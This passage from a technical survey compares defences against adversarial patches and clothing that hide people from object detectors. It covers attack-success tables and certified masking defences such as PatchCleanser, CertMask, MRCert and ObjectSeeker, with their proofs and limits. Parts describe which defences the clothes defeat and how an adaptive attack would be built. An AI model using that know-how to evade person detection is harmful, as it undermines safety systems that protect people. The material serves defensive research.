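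| Defence | Outfit made for undefended detector | Outfit made for adversarially trained detector | Outfit made for FNC | Combined outfit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 96.09 | 67.97 | 78.12 | 96.09 |
| Adversarial training | 5.47 | 76.56 | 7.81 | 64.84 |
| FNC | 95.31 | 46.88 | 99.22 | 98.44 |
| LGS | 28.12 | 78.91 | 13.28 | 82.81 |
| IDBD | 25.00 | 50.78 | 56.25 | 69.53 |
| SAC | 96.09 | 67.97 | 78.12 | 96.09 |
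| APE | 92.19 | 65.62 | 75.00 | 94.53 |
| UDF | 72.66 | 71.09 | 33.59 | 81.25 |
| Jedi | 78.91 | 83.59 | 96.88 | 87.50 |
| NAPGuard | 96.09 | 67.97 | 78.12 | 96.09 |

IDBD looks for high entropy and sharp changes between pixels, and UDF adds a trained frame to the image. Adversarial training is not a runtime defence. The combined outfit's success rate on the undefended detector is 96.06% in the abstract and 96.09% in the results.

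All the rates in the table are multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each outfit's test used 128 frames. With so few frames, many of them similar, gaps of several points between defences mean little, though the large gaps are still informative.

Adversarial training shows most clearly how testing only with fixed attacks can make a defence look more reliable than it is. Against the adversarially trained detector, the outfit made for the undefended detector hid the wearer in 5.47% of frames, while the outfit made for the defended one did so in 76.56%.

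LGS and IDBD also held up fairly well against the outfit made for the undefended detector. But the combined outfit succeeded against them in 82.81% and 69.53% of frames respectively, even though its optimisation included neither defence. It was therefore not an adaptive attack on seven of the nine defences. An attacker who targeted LGS or Jedi directly might do better, so these rates don't show the worst case.

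SAC and NAPGuard did not change the attack success rate of any outfit. Jedi sometimes increased it, from 78.12% to 96.88% in the case of the outfit made for FNC. Jedi was the best of the nine defences against the combined pattern in simulation, with an AP of 17.24, but came fifth in the physical test. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to unrealistic rendering, which suggests that simulation alone is not enough to evaluate defences against adversarial clothes.

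The two activation-based defences failed even against an attack that wasn't designed to defeat them. The outfit made to fool the undefended detector succeeded in 96.09% of frames with no defence, 95.31% with FNC and 92.19% with Adversarial Patch-Feature Energy (APE).

The combined outfit worked best from the front, where its success rate was above 80% against every defence. Most defences did best when the camera saw the wearer from the side, probably because less of the pattern was visible. The outfit's success rate over all angles fell with distance against every defence except adversarial training and Jedi, but it stayed above 20% against all nine at every distance tested. With no defence, the outfit hid the wearer from the detector in an average of 99.22% of frames when seen only from the front and back.

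### The premise that the clothes put in doubt

Adversarial clothes are the strongest reason to doubt the claim that a harmful attack needs over-activation. The claim is most convincing for a small patch, which has to outweigh the rest of the picture from a few positions. An outfit covers most of the person it is meant to hide, so the detector has little other evidence of a person and the pattern doesn't need to be unusually strong anywhere.

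FNC's failure supports this interpretation. The outfit made to defeat FNC hid the wearer in 99.22% of frames, so an attack can succeed in that network even though the defence keeps clipping the excess.

The result doesn't show whether the clothes would defeat Z-Mask. Zhang and colleagues cite Z-Mask but didn't include it among the nine defences, and they report no activation measurements for the clothes. The features may have been far above normal before each clipping step, in which case Z-Mask could still flag them. Z-Mask also compares activations with fixed statistics from clean images, so a large pattern can't raise its threshold as it raises FNC's cap. APE's failure is stronger evidence against Z-Mask, because APE also looks for outlying features at several levels, but the two methods measure and remove them differently.

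The argument for activation-based defences also assumes that an attack fails once the defence finds the adversarial pattern. That may not be true of adversarial clothes, because masking them also hides most of the wearer. Blacking out the clothes by hand in the existing frames would show whether Faster R-CNN still detects the person.

A proper test of Z-Mask would use the same kind of clothes. The attacker would optimise the pattern through the complete defence, measure success on the masked image, and search for at least as long as an ordinary attacker. The testers would also record the activations to see whether the successful patterns cause strong activations. The published adaptive tests discussed here do none of this, and they don't cover large patterns on clothing.

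ACAT carries information from one frame to the next, so it needs a separate test in which testers optimise and score the attack over whole videos. A pattern whose effect changes as the wearer turns might defeat the tracking even if Z-Mask finds it in every frame.

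## Can masking at inference come with a guarantee?

All the results so far come from tests against particular attacks, so a stronger attack could overturn any of them. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a given image, no patches up to a stated size and number can change a stated part of the output, whatever they look like and wherever they are. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the model, the defence and the proof.

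For a classifier, the certificate for an image x with the correct label y says that the defended model D satisfies

$$D(\tilde x)=y\quad\text{for every }\tilde x=r\odot x+(1-r)\odot z$$

Here r is a grid with 0 inside the patch and 1 elsewhere, for a patch in any allowed position, and z is any image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the proof succeeds. It is a lower bound on accuracy under attack (*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, 2023). Because the proof needs the correct label, developers normally calculate certified accuracy before deployment, and it doesn't guarantee that the model will correctly classify any single image that a camera records later.

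The size limit applies to the share of the image that a sticker covers, which grows as the camera gets closer. A sticker that fills 2% of the frame from four metres away fills about 8% from two metres, which may be too large for the certificate to cover.

The proof also assumes that the attacker changes no pixels outside the patch, so a certificate for one small square doesn't cover a patterned outfit or a projector that lights up a whole sign. It doesn't cover attacks on the camera itself or attacks that use sound either, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues also list.

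### Two rounds of masking

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, describe a certified defence that works with any image classifier. It uses a fixed set of square masks, arranged so that every allowed patch fits completely inside at least one of them. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k masks along each side, the spacing s and mask width m are

$$s=\left\lceil\frac{n-p+1}{k}\right\rceil,\qquad m=p+s-1$$

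With a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch (2% of the area) and k = 6, the masks are 64 pixels wide and start 33 pixels apart. Each of the 36 masks hides about 8% of the image, four times the area of the patch. Using fewer masks saves time, but they have to be larger.

The defence doesn't know which mask covers the patch, so it tries them all:

1. Classify the image once with each mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
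2. Otherwise, find the most common label. For each mask that gave a different label, keep that mask in place and add every mask in the set as a second one.
3. If all the two-mask predictions agree with the dissenting label, return it.
4. If no dissenting label passes this test, return the most common label from the first round.

Suppose a patch makes a classifier label a dog "cat". In the first round, 34 masks leave the label as "cat", one that partly covers the patch changes it to "fox", and one that completely covers the patch changes it to "dog". A majority vote would choose "cat". The second round adds another mask. "Fox" fails because one of the second masks covers the patch and changes the label to "dog". "Dog" passes because the first mask already covers the patch, and the classifier still recognises the dog whichever second mask is added.

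### Why the correct label survives

The proof requires the classifier f to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks:

$$f(x\odot m_i\odot m_j)=y\quad\text{for all }i,j$$

This includes i = j, which amounts to a single mask. The rest follows from one fact: if a mask m covers the patch, the masked attacked image and the masked clean image are identical, so x̃ ⊙ m = x ⊙ m. The defence can return a label in three ways, and none of them can produce a wrong one:

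- **All first-round labels agree.** At least one mask covers the patch and gives y, so they must all agree on y.
- **A dissenting label passes the second round.** If the label were wrong, the second mask that covers the patch would give y instead, and the label would fail the test.
- **The most common label wins by default.** If it were wrong, y would be among the dissenting labels, because the mask that covers the patch gives y. With that mask in place, every second mask also gives y, so the defence would already have returned it.

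The argument doesn't depend on how the attacker designed the patch, so an adaptive attack can't defeat it without exceeding the limits on patch size or number. But the condition is stricter than necessary, so an image that fails it may still be safe from every allowed patch.

Certifying an image with a set of 36 masks takes 666 forward passes, one for each single mask and one for each of the 630 different pairs. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the same count. In use, a clean image usually needs only 36 passes. If the prediction under one mask differs from the others, the defence runs up to 35 more, and the worst case is again 666. An attacker who can't change the label might therefore still slow the system down.

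### Accuracy and running time

Earlier certified defences such as *PatchGuard* (2020) use networks with small receptive fields, in which each feature depends on only a small area of the image. A patch can then corrupt only a few features, and the defence combines the features in a way that limits the influence of the corrupted ones.

For example, if each feature depends on a square 17 pixels wide and neighbouring squares start 8 pixels apart, a 32-pixel patch can affect at most 6 × 6 positions in a 26 × 26 grid, or about 5%. But a network that uses only small pieces of an image is worse at recognising objects.

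Xiang and colleagues compared the two approaches on ImageNet with a patch covering 2% of the image. The best version of PatchGuard had 54.6% clean accuracy and 26.0% certified accuracy, while PatchCleanser with a vision transformer reached 83.9% and 62.1%. PatchCleanser lowered the transformer's clean accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, from 84.8%, but about a quarter of the images the defended model classified correctly had no certificate.

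The better results took longer to compute. PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per image, compared with 44 for PatchGuard. Using fewer masks cut PatchCleanser's time to 79 milliseconds but lowered its certified accuracy to 44.3%.

Certified accuracy also falls when the attacker has more freedom. It was 46.1% for a patch 64 pixels wide and 20.5% for one 112 pixels wide, even with masks designed for those sizes. On a sample of 500 images, it was 68.2% for a square patch covering 1% of the image, but 49.8% when the patch could be any rectangle of that area. It was 63.2% for a single 2% square and 45.8% for two 1% squares.

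### Masks that hide the evidence

PatchCleanser needs a classifier that can recognise an object with two large pieces of the image missing. This is a problem for traffic signs because a mask in the centre can hide the digits of a speed limit. Saxena and colleagues tested the defence on 2,000 images of German signs, with a digital patch covering 2.4% of each image. A small convolutional network with normal training had an error rate of about 3% with masks at the border, but between 50% and 59% with the four central masks. None of the 651 speed-limit signs received a certificate.

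They then trained the classifiers on images with random pairs of the defence's own masks, more often near the centre. For ResNet-50, the results in per cent were:

| Training | Clean, defended | Certified | Patched, no defence | Patched, defended |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | 96.1 | 4.8 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| With masks | 93.7 | 60.0 | 80.7 | 85.7 |

When the classifier was trained normally, PatchCleanser slightly reduced accuracy on the patched images. Its proof, though valid, is of little use if hardly any images meet its condition. Training with masks solved much of the problem, but it changes the classifier's weights, so the improvement isn't due to the runtime defence alone. The same is true to a lesser extent of the original PatchCleanser results, because Xiang and colleagues had fine-tuned their classifiers on images with random squares blanked out.

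### Newer certificates for classifiers

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest certified accuracy among these ImageNet results, 75.5% for a 2% patch, with only one round of masking. Its masks overlap so that at least k of them cover any allowed patch. If all the predictions agree, CertMask returns the shared label. If they disagree, it returns the label that occurs exactly k times, or the most common label if none does.

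The printed proofs address mask placement but not this voting rule, which seems to have a serious flaw. With k = 6, suppose six masks cover the patch and give "dog", while all the others give "cat". The rule correctly returns "dog". But if a seventh mask covers most of the patch and also gives "dog", no label occurs exactly six times, so the rule returns "cat". An attacker could aim for this outcome, and it might also happen by accident. The 75.5% figure therefore still lacks a complete proof.

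CertMask's speed advantage is also uncertain. Its number of passes grows in proportion to the number of masks, not the square of that number, but it uses many more masks than PatchCleanser. By the paper's formula, its main ImageNet setting for a 2% patch needs 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, more than PatchCleanser's worst case of 666 passes. Lyu and colleagues report no running times.

PatchCURE (2024), by some of the researchers behind PatchCleanser, gains speed in a different way, by combining masking with small receptive fields. The early layers run once, and only the later layers run again for each mask.

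Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, address a different limitation, which is that a deployed system doesn't know the correct label or whether the image already contains a patch. One could use the model's own label instead and check whether it stays the same under every pair of masks. They prove that this check can never certify an image whose label a patch has already changed, because the mask that covers the patch restores the original label and so the predictions can't all agree.

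The defence MRCert uses up to four masks at once. If the model's label stays the same under every pair of masks, MRCert returns it, and certifies it if it also stays the same under every set of three. Otherwise, MRCert searches for a first mask after which the label stays the same under any two more, and certifies that label if it also stays the same under any three more. The certificate holds if the image is clean or contains one patch within the size limit. It guarantees that MRCert's label is the one it would give the clean image, though that label could be wrong.

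Zhou and colleagues tested this on 500 patched ImageNet images. Among the images whose label the patch had changed, MRCert returned a correct, certified label for 35.1% when the patch was 16 pixels wide and 24.8% when it was 32 pixels wide. PatchCURE certified none of these images, as expected from the proof, but it labelled more of the 500 images correctly (67.6%, compared with 62.4% for MRCert, with the smaller patch).

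The table compares the defences on clean ImageNet images, with certificates for a patch of about 32 × 32 pixels. The PatchCURE figures are from Zhou and colleagues. The row for improved training shows MSGreedyCutout, with figures reported by Lyu and colleagues.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| *PatchGuard* (2020) | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser (2021) | 83.9% | 62.1% |
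| PatchCleanser, improved training (2023) | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| PatchCURE (2024) | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| CertMask (2025), proof incomplete | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| MRCert (2026) | 81.3% | 39.5% |

Excluding CertMask, certified accuracy has improved by less than three points since 2021, and most of the newer work offers other benefits. MRCert gives up certified accuracy on clean images so that it can certify attacked ones. It is also too slow for live video, taking about 2.4 seconds per image on one RTX 3090 graphics card, or 34 hours for the whole ImageNet validation set.

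### Several objects in one picture

A multi-label classifier lists everything in an image without locating it. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and applies PatchCleanser to each. This takes little extra time, because one pass through the network produces the predictions for every class. The certificate gives a minimum number of correctly identified classes, and upper limits on how many are missed and how many are wrongly reported.

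These limits can be improved because a single patch can be in only one place. Suppose a patch in the bottom left corner could hide a dog and a bicycle from the classifier, and one near the top could hide the people. None of the three classes has a certificate on its own, but no single patch can hide all three, so the classifier will always find at least one.

On clean COCO images, average precision was 91.1 without a defence and 85.3 with PatchDEMUX. Certified average precision against a 2% patch was 41.8, or 44.9 when Jacob and colleagues took the patch's location into account. On PASCAL VOC, the clean scores were 96.1 without the defence and 92.6 with it, and the certified score was 56.0. Many objects in COCO are small, so a mask can easily hide one completely.

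Reducing the number of masks from 36 to 16 lowered average precision by at most 2 points. It also cuts the maximum number of passes from 666 to 136, so 16 masks are a good choice when time is short.

### What detector certificates promise

For object detectors, *DetectorGuard* (2021) uses a second, robust classifier to estimate where objects are in the image. If it finds strong evidence of an object where the ordinary detector reports no box, DetectorGuard raises an alert. Otherwise, it passes on the detector's boxes unchanged.

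ObjectSeeker (2023) tries to recover the missing objects. It draws vertical and horizontal lines across the image, blanks out everything on one side of each line, and runs the detector on each masked copy. It then removes boxes that duplicate those from the original image and merges the rest. If a patch is to the left of a line and a pedestrian to the right, the copy with the left side blanked out shows the pedestrian without the patch. If the patch is on the pedestrian's chest, the detector has to recognise the pedestrian from the part of their body on one side of the patch.

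The two certificates make different promises about a given object in a given image:

- **DetectorGuard:** no allowed patch can hide the object without triggering an alert.
- **ObjectSeeker:** whatever the allowed patch, the output will contain a box that overlaps the object by at least a stated amount.

DetectorGuard's guarantee doesn't ensure that a car can locate a pedestrian, and an attacker may be able to trigger alerts at will. ObjectSeeker's guarantee allows a bounding box that fits the object loosely, and it doesn't rule out extra boxes. Both guarantees cover only hiding attacks, so neither protects against appearing attacks.

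An alert is easier to guarantee than a correct answer, but the advantage can be small in practice. Xiang and colleagues compared PatchCleanser with Minority Reports, a classifier defence that only raises alerts. Minority Reports reached a certified accuracy of up to 74.3%. But when the two defences had a clean accuracy of about 84%, each certified about 60% of the images.

### A test score and a guarantee

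In the APDE benchmark, Zheng and colleagues compared both detector defences with uncertified ones, using T-SEA patches, which hide people from detectors. The table shows average precision on people for one and two patches. NAPGuard and NutNet are uncertified.

| Detector and number of patches | No defence | DetectorGuard | ObjectSeeker | NAPGuard | NutNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| YOLOv3, one patch | 32.20 | 68.50 | 69.16 | 87.37 | 87.42 |
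| YOLOv3, two patches | 29.83 | 68.32 | 68.91 | 85.23 | 84.04 |
| Faster R-CNN, one patch | 43.67 | 70.63 | 71.45 | 85.92 | 86.12 |
| Faster R-CNN, two patches | 41.04 | 70.04 | 71.03 | 84.14 | 83.57 |

The two uncertified defences did much better against these patches. With one patch on YOLOv3, NutNet and NAPGuard were nearly level, about 18 points ahead of ObjectSeeker. With two, NAPGuard was slightly ahead of NutNet. The certified defences lost less when there were two patches, but Zheng and colleagues warn that the computation ObjectSeeker needs grows exponentially with the number of patches. DetectorGuard's score is hard to interpret because an alert doesn't add the missing boxes, and the test description omits how alerts count towards average precision.

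None of these scores measures a guarantee, not even those of the certified defences. For a classifier, three quantities are always in this order, as long as the attack stays within the certificate's limits:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under the worst attack}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under one attack}$$

A test with T-SEA measures how well a defended detector performs against that particular attack. For an uncertified defence such as NutNet, the score against the worst attack could be far lower, and testers can only check by searching for stronger attacks. A certificate gives a lower bound on the worst-case score, but that bound may be well below the defence's score in most tests.

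The gap can be large, as the traffic-sign results show. With mask-based training, ResNet-50 classified 85.7% of the patched signs correctly, but only 60.0% had a certificate. The other 25.7% were classified correctly under a patch optimised against the undefended classifier. Some of these may be safe from every allowed patch without meeting the proof's strict condition, while others might be misclassified under a patch designed to defeat the defence.
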